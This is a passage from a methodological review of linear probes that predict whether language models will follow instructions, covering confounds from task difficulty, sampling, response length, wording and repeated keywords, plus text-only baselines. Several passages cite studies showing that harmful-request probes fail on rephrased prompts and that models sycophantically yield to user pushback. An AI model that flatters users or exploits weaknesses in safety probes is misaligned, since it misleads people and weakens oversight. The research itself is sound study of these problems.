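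Even if the pooled probe has a low within-type score, each type might have its own direction for adherence, which a single linear probe trained on all types might miss. Separate probes for each type would detect this, although they would be noisy with 70 training tasks each.

Heo and colleagues favour the explanation that different instruction types have different directions. They take the near-chance results on unseen types as a sign that a "global" instruction-following dimension may not exist, and suggest that the types have different geometries in the models' activations. That explanation requires the probe to predict success within the types it was trained on. If within-type scores on unseen tasks are well above 0.5, the explanation stands, but the probe may be detecting either adherence or only the difficulty of each prompt. If they are near 0.5 even for separate probes, these activations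 provide no evidence of any adherence direction, global or local, and the headline scores reflect which instruction the model was given.

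## Separating adherence from task difficulty

A probe that scores well within one instruction type may only be ranking prompts by how hard the instruction is to follow. For example, avoiding the word "resume" is hard when writing a resume and trivial when writing a recipe. This is a serious possibility because difficulty is fairly easy to recover from activations.

### How well activations encode difficulty

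Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict the difficulty ratings of mathematics and programming problems. The ratings for problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for school students, were calculated from the students' results using a statistical method similar to chess ratings. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with these ratings. The best correlation was 0.81 for programming problems, also rated from human results, but only 0.58 for GSM8K, a set of school word problems rated from language models' results.

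Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode difficulty for humans better than difficulty for language models. However, the AMC and GSM8K contain different questions, which could also explain the gap. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* avoids this problem by predicting both kinds of difficulty for the same AMC questions, using activations from before the response. The model's own success rate is an estimate from 50 responses per question for the two Qwen models and five for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has three settings for how long it reasons. The baselines are a classifier given the question's words, with more weight on rarer ones, and another given only its word count. These are the rank correlations:

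| Target | Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS low | GPT-OSS medium | GPT-OSS high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty | Words | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty | Length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Own success rate | Linear probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
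| Own success rate | Words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Own success rate | Length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The probes beat both baselines on both targets, and again they predict human difficulty much better than the model's own success. As GPT-OSS reasons for longer, the probes' score for predicting its success falls from 0.58 to 0.40. The word baseline, which doesn't use activations, also falls from 0.42 to 0.25, so success rates probably became harder to predict by any method. A model that solves more of the questions has less variation in its success rate, and five responses per question allow only six possible values. The fall in the probes' score therefore may not mean that the activations contain less information about the model's success.

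Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that predicts whether it will answer a factual question correctly. They took the difference between its average activations on questions it got right and on questions it got wrong. A direction learned from general trivia also predicted success on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, where it did better than classifiers trained on a numerical summary of the question's text. On new trivia questions, one of the text classifiers did slightly better than the probe. No method worked well on the math problems in GSM8K. The transfer to new subjects is therefore the best evidence that the probe detects something about the model's own knowledge, but this evidence does not extend to mathematical reasoning.

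These labels record whether answers were correct, not whether the model followed instructions. But the activations come from the end of the prompt, where researchers also probe for adherence, so an adherence probe could use the same information about difficulty. Steering doesn't show whether a probe detects adherence or difficulty either, since Lugoloobi and Russell got a small mathematics model to solve more problems by pushing its activations towards "easy".

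### Ten responses with one activation

Suppose a model answers the same refund request ten times, and seven of the answers follow the instruction to use JSON. All ten answers share one activation at the last prompt token, because the model computes it before sampling any of them. A probe on that activation therefore gives every answer the same score, so its AUROC within this prompt is exactly 0.5.

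A probe does best by outputting the prompt's success rate, 0.7, which gives an average loss of 0.61 on the ten responses. An output of 0.9, for example, gives 0.76. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues note that random sampling limits any such classifier, and they avoided the problem by having models always pick the most probable token.

Sampling also limits the score across prompts. If a model follows the instruction 70 percent of the time on half of the prompts and 20 percent of the time on the other half, a probe that predicts every success rate exactly reaches an AUROC of only 0.75. A mediocre probe could get the same score if each prompt's outcome were fixed. A study that samples its responses should therefore estimate this ceiling and report it next to the probe's score.

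Ten responses to one prompt are therefore also not ten independent examples for the probe. If they are split between the training and test sets, the probe will be tested on an activation it was trained on. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), a study of models that control robots, handles repeated trials properly by treating the instruction as the unit of analysis. It runs each of 36 instructions 20 times per model and compares the instruction's single probe score with its success over the 20 runs.

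Always picking the most probable token removes the randomness of sampling, but it doesn't separate adherence from difficulty. Before the model responds, saying that it will follow an instruction means the same as saying that it tends to comply with that prompt. If a researcher defines difficulty as the model's own rate of failing to comply and holds it constant, an adherence probe has nothing left to predict.

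The same probe score could come from a signal about the model's chance of complying or from a signal about how hard the task is, with or without an instruction. In the first case, I think the model does, in a sense, represent whether it will comply, so difficulty isn't a confound. Telling the two cases apart requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on this model's adherence.

The simplest measure of task difficulty is the model's success rate at the task without the instruction. If the prompt asks for a resume that doesn't contain the word "resume", this measures how hard it is to write a good resume but misses the difficulty added by the restriction. A second model's success rate on the full prompt covers both, to the extent that the same things are hard for both models. If the probe still predicts adherence among prompts with the same success rate on the second model, it is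 detecting information specific to the probed model. A null result is less informative because two models with similar training may fail for the same reasons, and controlling for the second model's success then removes part of the signal being tested.

### Checking competence first

A model can break an instruction because it ignored it or because it couldn't do the task. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, separate these by giving a model the same question under two instructions. One asks for the usual answer. The other asks for something different: a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to a mathematics problem. They then calculate a failure rate using only the questions that the model answered correctly under the usual instruction:

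failure rate = P(usual answer when told to deviate | correct answer when asked normally)

The condition matters most for weak models. When Qwen3.5-0.8B had to double its answers on MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems, it gave the original correct answer only 15 percent of the time. That looks like 85 percent compliance. But the model could solve only 9 percent of the problems in the first place, and among those it ignored the instruction 61 percent of the time. (This is a rough figure, because 9 percent of 180 is about 16 problems.)

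A model can also fail to follow an instruction when the task is easy. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Qwen3.5-2B answered 80 percent of questions correctly. When told to choose a wrong option, it still chose the right one on 92 percent of the questions it could answer correctly. The 27-billion-parameter version did so on 0.5 percent.

In a probing study, researchers can check whether the model is able to do the tasks by running each one once without the instruction and keeping only those it completes. This removes failures caused by incompetence, but the remaining tasks can still differ in difficulty.

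### Scoring the kind of answer

Farajidizaji and Raina's failure rate is a weak measure of adherence on mathematics problems because it counts every answer except the original one as a success. If the correct answer is 40 and the model is told to double it, 80 shows compliance and 40 shows that the model ignored the instruction. An answer of 57 shows neither, but would still count as a success. A probe trained on these labels would partly learn to predict arithmetic errors and classify them as adherence.

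It is better to record the kind of answer separately from its correctness. Under the refund rule, the kind is JSON or prose, and correctness is whether the answer states the refund policy accurately:

| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **JSON** | followed, task done | followed, task failed |
| **Prose** | not followed, task done | not followed, task failed |

Suppose a model is told to answer questions about a policy in JSON, and the adherence label depends only on whether each answer is in JSON or prose. A researcher can then calculate the probe's AUROC for distinguishing JSON from prose separately for accurate and inaccurate answers. A probe that detects only whether the model will get the policy right should score about 0.5 in each group, but it could score well above 0.5 on the pooled answers if JSON answers are accurate more often. IFEval's checking programs already ignore whether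 the task was done, so its labels suit this purpose, but a separate check is needed to grade accuracy.

### Comparing within difficulty bands

With an independent measure of difficulty, a researcher can sort prompts into bands and compare successes only with failures in the same band. Suppose a model follows the JSON rule on 180 of 200 easy prompts and 100 of 200 hard ones. Easy prompts then make up 64 percent of the successes but only 17 percent of the failures, so a probe that detects only the band has a pooled AUROC of 0.74, even though its AUROC within each band is 0.5.

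This is the same calculation as the within-type AUROC, with difficulty in place of instruction type, and a careful study would control for both at once. Difficulty, unlike instruction type, has to be estimated. If a second model's true success rate on a prompt is 70 percent, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points with five responses and about 6 with 50. Noisy estimates put some hard prompts in the easy band, where a probe that detects only difficulty can still rank them below the easy ones. A within-band score slightly above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects adherence, unless the estimates are accurate and the bands are narrow.

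Regression is the main alternative to comparing cases within difficulty bands. The researcher predicts adherence from difficulty and other known features, then adds the probe's score and checks whether the prediction improves. This uses all the data, but it assumes that the regression model describes the effect of difficulty correctly. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that problem difficulty, answer form and reasoning length all predict whether an answer is correct. One of its analyses uses both methods, first comparing cases within bins and then fitting a logistic model.

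Neither method can work if a band contains only successes or only failures. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes this problem for probes of factual correctness. If a test consists of easy questions about the past and questions about events after the model's training data ended, "correct" and "before the cutoff" are almost the same label. The paper's remedy is to add obscure questions about the past that the model gets wrong, and to test the probe only on questions about the past. For adherence, the data need easy tasks with instructions the model often breaks, such as a two-line joke that must avoid a common word, and hard tasks with instructions it usually follows, such as a proof that must end with a fixed phrase.

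### Same prompt, different outcomes

The most direct way to hold difficulty constant is to compare a success and a failure on the same prompt. The two have identical activations before the response, so a probe can tell them apart only after the responses begin to differ. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) takes this approach with AI agents, which work through a task over many turns. It trains probes on activations after the first, third, fifth and tenth turns and calculates the AUROC within each task. It also never splits runs of the same task between training and test data.

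*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) illustrates the task-difficulty confound with a probe trained on activations from 48 tokens into an answer to predict whether the answer would be correct. Across questions, adding the activations to a baseline of question features raised the AUROC by only about 0.05. When the study paired a correct answer with an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe picked the correct one in 71 percent of 237 pairs.

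The probe's accuracy on pairs of responses to the same prompt looks like a signal beyond difficulty, but most of it came from when the incorrect answer stated its conclusion. The probe was right in 76 percent of the 185 pairs where the incorrect answer stated its conclusion first, but in only 52 percent of the other 52 pairs, which is about chance. A classifier given only the words of the same 48 tokens was right in 76 percent of all pairs, so the probe added nothing to what a reader could see in the text. Comparing responses to the same prompt rules out difficulty as an explanation but introduces the response's visible text as a new one.

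A probe at the last prompt token needs a different comparison, between two nearly identical prompts with different outcomes. Such pairs are common. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the word limit in 48 IFEval prompts. With Qwen3-8B, changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could turn many successes into failures.

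IFEval++ adds nine variants to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three variants rephrase the prompt, three add a demand that the checking program doesn't test, and three alter the requirement or the task. For example, a request for a blog post of "at least 400 words" might become a request for one of "around 450 words". A model passes a group only if it satisfies the original prompt and all nine variants. GPT-5 passed 95.9 percent of the original prompts but only 78.4 percent of the groups. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 87.6 and 58.8 percent.

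Judging by its figures, Qwen3-8B's outcomes within a group are strongly related. If each version passed independently at the original rate of 87.6 percent, the model would pass only about 27 percent of the groups, less than half the actual share. Most of this similarity presumably comes from the shared task and instruction type, so comparisons between groups are a poor test of adherence.

The useful groups are those with mixed outcomes. The gap between Qwen3-8B's two scores means that in at least 156 groups it passed the original prompt and failed at least one variant. A probe that ranked a success above a failure in 60 percent of these groups would be about two and a half standard deviations above chance. However, some variants add a demand, which makes the prompt longer, or change a requirement, which may make it harder to meet. A stricter test would use only the originals and their rephrasings,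 which ask for the same thing. Qwen3-8B passed all four of these prompts in 79.5 percent of groups. That leaves at least 44 groups in which it passed the original and failed a rephrasing, which is enough to detect a strong effect but not a weak one.

### The IFEval++ probe

Dong and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether a model would follow these prompts, using the activation at the last prompt token. They trained it on 200 successes and 200 failures and tested it on 600 of each. They compared it with the model's stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 9, and with the prompt's perplexity. The AUROC scores were:

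| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| Perplexity | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| Probe | 0.757 | 0.759 |

The comparison between the first and last rows is uneven, because the probe learned from 400 labelled outcomes and the model stated its confidence without seeing any. It is therefore weak evidence that models know more about their own compliance than they can express. A text-only baseline trained on the same 400 prompts would be a fairer comparison for the probe. The perplexity result is more useful, since it makes it unlikely that the probe merely detects how unfamiliar a prompt's wording is to the model.

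A larger concern is that variants of the same prompt may have been in both the training and test sets. Dong and colleagues call the two sets "non-overlapping", which rules out identical prompts but not variants, and they don't mention keeping all variants of a prompt in the same set. If they drew both sets at random from the benchmark's 5,410 prompts, about half of the test prompts would have at least one variant in the training set. A probe could then predict the outcome for a prompt about a blog post on sleep from the outcome of another version in its training data.

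The effect may be small. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which probes models on altered versions of their own reasoning, kept all examples from the same question together and found that not doing so changed its results by at most two percentage points. But that study had thousands of base questions and a different label, so its result may not carry over to 400 training prompts. Dong and colleagues have released their code and data, so anyone could repeat the test with whole groups held out. They also chose each model's best layer by its score on the test prompts, which would raise the reported figures slightly.

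Holding out groups wouldn't remove the effect of instruction type. Dong and colleagues give success rates by type for Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of one of the probed models. The rates range from 62 percent for letter counts to 100 percent for choosing from a list of fixed answers. Scoring each prompt by its type alone would give an AUROC of about 0.76 if every type had the same number of prompts. This estimate uses a different model and a simplified mix of types, so its match with the probe's 0.757 is partly luck. Still, type could account for the probe's whole score. Ranking successes against failures within groups would control for type, task and most of the difficulty.

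### When strong models rarely fail

All these comparisons depend on failures, and strong models produce few on simple instructions. GPT-5 scored 95.9 percent on IFEval, which means about 22 failures among 541 prompts, or fewer than one for each of the 25 instruction types. Outside researchers can't probe GPT-5 because its weights are private, but the open model Llama-3.3-70B scored 92.1 percent, or only about 43 failures.

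The remaining failures also tend to concentrate in a few types. On IFEval++, GPT-5 followed 80 percent of instructions to write only in capitals, but at least 99 percent of instructions in nine of the 25 types. If all types were equally common, five would account for 63 percent of its failures: writing only in capitals, writing only in lower case, using a set number of capitalised words, answering in JSON, and repeating the prompt before answering. Three of these concern capital letters, so a probe that detected only whether a prompt mentions capitals would identify many of the failures. Dong and colleagues balanced their data to equal numbers of successes and failures, but this doesn't prevent the problem unless each type is also balanced.

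Label errors matter more when failures are rare. Dong and colleagues corrected several dozen IFEval prompts that conflicted with the programs used to check them or couldn't be satisfied. One asked for the letter "o" at least six times, while the program required fewer than six. A few such errors would hardly matter among 200 failures, but they could make up a substantial share of 22, and a probe might learn to detect badly written test cases.

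Small numbers of failures can also distort comparisons between models or settings. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, the AUROC of a probe on GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as the model reasoned for longer. These figures are averages over three sets of mathematics questions, one of which has only 30 questions. At the highest reasoning setting, the model got 28 of them right. With only two failures, the AUROC of a random score has a standard deviation of 0.21, so this one set could shift the average by about 0.07 by chance.

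Researchers can get more failures by using harder instructions, weaker models or more variants of each prompt. Harder instructions may only add a type of instruction that the model nearly always fails, and results from a weaker model may not hold for a stronger one. Variants are more useful because the model often fails one version of a prompt and passes another. In IFEval++, even GPT-5 passed the original prompt but failed a variant in at least 95 groups of related prompts, over four times its number of failures on the original benchmark.

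## Checking length, shared words and phrasing

Adding variants of each prompt gives a study more failures, but the variants also differ in length and wording. A probe could use either difference to rank successes above failures. Researchers can measure both from the text alone, so they can check for them before training a probe.

### How length relates to adherence

Greater response length can predict failure on one type of instruction and success on another. Suppose each word a model writes has a 0.5 percent chance of being a particular word. If the instruction forbids that word, a 100-word response complies 61 percent of the time and a 300-word response 22 percent of the time. If the instruction requires the word, the rates are 39 percent and 78 percent.

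Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, found that responses which broke IFEval's instructions tended to be longer, although the direction varied between instruction types. They studied the same four models as the earlier work on IFEval-simple but asked a different question: given a finished response, can the model tell whether it follows the instruction? They compared a linear probe with six other scores. One was sequence probability, the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to the response's tokens. Every extra token lowers this product, as its relation to perplexity shows:

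log(sequence probability) = −n × log(perplexity)

where n is the number of tokens. With a perplexity of 1.25, a response of 100 tokens has a log probability of −22.3 and one of 150 tokens has −33.5. Perplexity averages over tokens, which removes the direct effect of length.

Heo, Xiong and colleagues built one data set from responses that five language models had written at their natural lengths. For the other, GPT-4 wrote both correct and incorrect responses, and its prompt told it to match the length of the correct one. Some errors were obvious and others subtle. If the instruction asked for ten placeholders, an obviously wrong response might contain two and a subtly wrong one eight. These are the AUROC scores, averaged over instruction types:

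| Model | Sequence probability, natural lengths | Sequence probability, matched, obvious errors | Sequence probability, matched, subtle errors | Probe, natural lengths | Probe, matched, obvious errors | Probe, matched, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
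| Phi-3-mini | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

Sequence probability stops being useful once the response lengths match. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 wrote the matched responses and other models wrote the natural ones. But perplexity, which uses the same token probabilities and adjusts for length, scored only 0.42 to 0.52 on the natural responses, so length probably supplied most of sequence probability's signal.

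On natural responses, the probe's lead over sequence probability ranges from −0.01 to 0.09, and for LLaMA-2-7B the trained probe did no better than this score, which mostly measures length. On the matched responses with obvious errors, the probes scored 0.72 to 0.79, so they must have detected something other than length. That could be adherence, but GPT-4 may also have changed other things when told to write a response that clearly disregards the instruction. Subtle errors, such as a difference between eight placeholders and ten, should involve fewer other changes, and on these the probes scored only 0.51 to 0.58.

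Every model received the same ready-made responses, so these probes tested whether a response had followed its instruction, not whether the model would follow it. Averaging over instruction types also limits how much type affects the scores, which a single pooled AUROC does not do.

### Matching by length

Researchers can ask for equal lengths when they commission the responses, but when they probe a model's own responses, they have to select from what it wrote. The strictest method pairs each success with a failure of the same length. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) tried this with prompts, comparing mathematics problems with short factual questions, and had only 20 usable examples left. It then switched to matching within length bins.

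To match by bins, a researcher divides the responses by length, counts the successes and failures in each bin, and randomly discards cases from the larger group until the two are equal. With made-up counts for 500 responses, this gives:

| Words in response | Successes | Failures | Kept from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 to 199 | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 to 299 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
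| 300 or more | 10 | 90 | 10 |

Before matching, a classifier given only the length bin has an AUROC of 0.81. After matching, its AUROC is exactly 0.5, but only 240 of the 500 responses remain. Long successes and short failures make up a larger share of these than of the original 500, so the result may not hold for typical responses.

Length can still vary within a bin. In the open-ended top bin, the successes might have about 310 words and the failures 900. Narrower bins reduce this problem but discard more data. As with difficulty, another remedy is to keep all the responses and calculate the AUROC within each bin. The probe may still learn length during training, but this won't raise the within-bin AUROC much.

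Length can still distinguish two classes of text when their average lengths are equal. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied whether models give in when a user pushes back. For each of two kinds of sycophancy, about facts and about opinions, they generated 3,000 prompts and then cut the resulting conversations down to 1,000 so that the two classes had the same mean length. As a hypothetical example of what matching means can miss, suppose nine in ten failures have 100 words, the tenth has 600, and every success has 150. Both groups average 150 words, yet a success is longer than a randomly chosen failure 90 percent of the time.

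A linear probe might also use differences in how much response length varies within each class, even if the average length is the same. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) found distinct clusters of internal features for responses under 1,000 tokens and over 8,000, separated weakly in early layers and more clearly in middle and late ones. A probe that puts weight on both clusters could identify unusually short and unusually long responses together.

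Regression can control for length without discarding data. The researcher predicts the probe's score from length, subtracts the prediction, and calculates the AUROC of what remains. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) did this for a score that sums over an answer's tokens and therefore grows with length. For single answers, all but one AUROC changed by at most 0.01. The AUROC for telling an "owl-loving" generator's answers from those of a generator with no prompt fell from 0.88 to 0.81. This drop is a good reason to check every comparison separately.

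### When following the instruction changes the length

Suppose JSON answers under the refund rule average 40 words and prose answers average 120. The model's compliance is then one cause of the difference in length. Matching on length would keep mostly long JSON answers and short prose answers, and could remove part of the difference an adherence probe is supposed to detect.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes this problem outside probing. One training stage made the model's responses about a tenth as long and also changed how often they contained disclosures. Adding response length to a regression reversed the sign of the estimated training effect. The researchers discarded that result because training itself had changed the length. Instead, they assigned target lengths to the responses and compared models at the same target,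 whether or not the responses met it.

A probing study can do the same by randomly adding "in about 50 words" or "in about 150 words" to its prompts and comparing successes with failures at the same requested length. However, this adds a second instruction, which may affect whether the model follows the first.

Prompt length doesn't have this problem, because the prompt is written before the model responds. Researchers can freely match prompts on length, as the study of evaluation awareness and format does. But two prompts of the same length can still differ in how well models follow them.

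### Wording that changes compliance

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave models 100 short factual or explanatory tasks, each with an exact word count of 5, 8, 10 or 12. They expressed the requirement in several ways and checked every response with the same program. In one comparison, nine models answered each version three times:

| Instruction | Success rate | Difference in points |
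|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% | – |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% | −6.7 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% | −18.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% | −21.1 |

The second version tests a longer instruction, and the third tests a later position for the number. The 95 percent intervals for the drops are 4.3 to 9.2 points for the second version and 15.1 to 21.3 for the third, so neither drop is likely to be noise. These labels are a little imprecise, because the number is already the tenth of eleven words in the second version. The second and third versions differ in length by only one word, but their success rates differ by 11.5 points, so matching prompts by length would not remove that gap.

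Negative wording doesn't explain the differences either. In a larger comparison of eleven models, "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did about as well as the direct instruction (50.1 versus 49.5 percent). For an instruction to answer in JSON, the effects of wording differed in direction.

If a data set contained the four versions in equal numbers and a model had the average success rates above, a classifier given only the wording would have an AUROC of 0.60. The task is the same in all four versions, so the classifier would do better than chance only because wording affects compliance. A probe may therefore be detecting a cause of failure that operates inside the model. That would fit the earlier finding that rephrasing moved activations closer to the probe's direction than changes in difficulty did.

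Controlling for wording can therefore remove part of the real effect. Comparing successes with failures within one wording tests whether the probe detects anything besides wording, but a poor result doesn't mean that the model has no information about its own compliance. It also helps to train the probe on some wordings and test whether it predicts the success rate of a new one. A probe that has only memorised which sentences go with failure should do badly.

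The differences between models make this test stricter. Under the wording "Use no word count except N", 24.1 percent of the model pairs that had a clear order under the direct instruction swapped places. A probe on one model should therefore predict that model's response to a new wording better than it predicts another model's. If it predicts both equally well, it may have learned which wordings are confusing to models in general.

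### Words repeated from the prompt

Instructions that require or forbid a word create another cue. A successful response must repeat "career" if the prompt requires it, while a response that repeats "resume" fails if the prompt forbids it. A probe on the response could just detect whether it repeats a word from the instruction. For a single instruction type, this is close to what the checking program does, so it may be reasonable to call it adherence to that type. But a probe that learned this cue from required words would rank cases backwards on forbidden words, and vice versa.

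With conditional rules, the user's message often repeats a word from the condition. Most customers who ask about refunds write "refund", which also appears in the operator's rule. If 80 percent of the messages where the rule applies contain the word, and 10 percent of the others do, then checking for the word alone predicts whether the rule applies with an AUROC of 0.85.

Models retain a strong trace of exact words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared activations for the same word used in different senses with activations for different words that share a meaning. At every layer of GPT-2 and the other small models it studied, activations overlapped more when the word was shared than when the meaning was. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that shared wording can distort measures of how similarly a model represents two texts.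 Activations therefore carry plenty of information for a probe that looks for the rule's words in the user's message.

Separating the word from the condition requires four kinds of message:

| | Rule applies | Rule does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| **Contains "refund"** | "Can I get a refund?" | "My refund arrived, thanks. When do you open?" |
| **Does not contain it** | "I want my money back." | "When do you open?" |

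The most informative pairs combine a message where the instruction applies but the repeated word is absent with one where the word appears but the instruction doesn't apply. A probe for applicability should score "I want my money back" above "My refund arrived", whereas a probe for the repeated word ranks every such pair in the opposite order. A data set can't distinguish the two probes if the word appears in most messages where the instruction applies and in few where it doesn't.

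The same weakness has appeared in probes for malicious requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on malicious and harmless prompts. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while preserving the grammar, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. Accuracy was between 98.6 and 100 percent on the original malicious prompts but 8 to 37 percent on the cleaned ones, most of which the probes still classified as malicious. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned phrasing and trigger words. This shows what those probes used, but the activations could still have contained information about harm. The training data did little to make the probes use that information instead of phrasing.

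An applicability study can make a similar substitution by changing "Can I get a refund?" to "Can I get a receipt?" The form of the question stays the same, but the rule no longer applies, so the probe's score should fall. The change removes the repeated word "refund", so the study also needs the "My refund arrived" messages.

Researchers can sort the cases in an existing data set by nearby words. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) did this when studying whether a model settles on "walk" or "drive" before it finishes reasoning. It read out an answer from activations and checked which of the two words appeared within 25 tokens. When only "walk" appeared, the read-out was "walk" in 12 of 13 cases, so those cases are poor evidence of a decision. Both words appeared about equally often in 89 of the 110 cases, and the study based its main argument on these. An applicability study can do the equivalent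 by calculating the AUROC separately for messages with and without the rule's keyword.

### Building a text-only baseline

Researchers can't anticipate every revealing word, so they also need a text-only baseline that is given the same text as the probe. For a probe on the last prompt token, that text is the whole prompt, and for a probe on the fiftieth response token, it is the prompt and the first fifty response tokens.

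The simplest baseline uses only length. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and found that character count alone had an AUROC of 0.508. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, probed for a question's level in Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale of educational tasks that runs from remembering to creating. They tested whether question length differed between levels, got a p-value of 0.053, and concluded that length was unlikely to explain their results. That p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. An AUROC would be more useful because it measures how well length predicts the level, which a p-value doesn't measure.

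The next check is a logistic regression on word counts, with more weight on rarer words. Several versions are worth trying. Tsatsos got an AUROC of 0.679 with single words and 0.680 after adding pairs of adjacent words, but 0.728 with sequences of three to five characters. Trying only single words would have overstated the probe's lead by 0.05.

The last baseline uses the model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer processes them. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes models for information about who wrote a text, averages these vectors over the text's tokens and trains a probe on the result. In a chat model, the last prompt token is usually the same formatting marker in every conversation, so a probe on its input embedding alone would always give an AUROC of 0.5. The average does contain information about which words appear, but not about their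 order or how they affect each other. If a probe on a later layer does no better than this baseline, there is no sign that the model's processing helped.

All of these classifiers should use the same training and test splits as the probe, with variants of the same prompt kept in the same split. The researcher then subtracts the strongest baseline's score from the probe's. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* does this with four baselines, but notes that the comparison slightly favours the probe, because the probe's score is the best from 29 layers and the baseline score is the best of only four. *Why2Speak* (2026) avoids this by choosing the layer using only the training data.

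Small training sets also favour the probe. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a word-count classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples but 0.836 with 500. Such a classifier must learn from the labels what each word indicates, while a model's activations may already group words with related meanings. Many adherence studies have only a few hundred training prompts, so some of a probe's lead over a word-count classifier may disappear with more data.

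### How far probes beat the text

Published results vary widely. Baez and colleagues probed for factual and opinion sycophancy. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probed for which of ten emotions a description expresses. Guessing is right 10 percent of the time for the ten emotions and 16.7 percent of the time for the six Bloom levels.

| Study | Property | Best text-only baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
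| Baez and colleagues | Factual sycophancy, Gemma-3-12B | 0.97 AUROC | 0.98 AUROC |
| Baez and colleagues | Opinion sycophancy, Gemma-3-12B | 0.91 AUROC | 0.93 AUROC |
| Baez and colleagues | Factual sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 AUROC | 0.91 AUROC |
| Baez and colleagues | Opinion sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 AUROC | 0.92 AUROC |
| *From Encoding to Generation* | Emotion | 54.6% accuracy | 63.6% accuracy |
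| Raimondi and Gabbrielli | Bloom level | 73% accuracy | 90% accuracy |

The sycophancy data had balanced lengths, but the text baseline still nearly matched the probe in three of the four cases. These probes read the end of the conversation, after the model had agreed or disagreed with the user, so the baseline could use the words of the reply. The probe has a clearer advantage on Bloom levels, where it beats the baseline's 73 percent by 17 points. Questions at different levels tend to use characteristic verbs, such as "define" or "design", which helps explain the baseline's score. In the emotion study, the input embeddings reached 54.5 percent, almost the same as word counts, so the further gain of nine points appeared only after the model had processed the text.

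A model may represent a property even if a probe for it only ties with the word-count baseline. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, word counts alone had AUROC scores of 0.90 to 0.98 for detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which left a probe little room to do better. On sentiment, where individual words are less predictive, the method based on activations beat word counts by 13 points. A probe must beat the baseline to support a claim about what it detects on a particular data set. If the two tie, the researcher should look for data in which the words alone don't determine the label.

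### Why a lead over the baseline is not enough

Activations from before the response can't contain information that the prompt lacks, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could in principle match any probe trained on them. A probe's lead over word counts shows that the model has made something easier to extract. This might be whether a rule applies, but it might also be the topic, the instruction type or the difficulty of the task. For example, a model that has learned that "money back" means "refund" would give a probe an advantage over word counts even if the model never related the message to the operator's rule.

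Tsatsos tested probes on requests designed to defeat keyword matching, such as questions about killing a person and killing a Python process. On four models the probes scored 0.878 to 0.931, ahead of the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20. On a second set of prompts, which neither the probes nor the text classifier had trained on, the lead was 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes therefore detected something that the text classifier missed, but part of what they detected was the appearance of harm.

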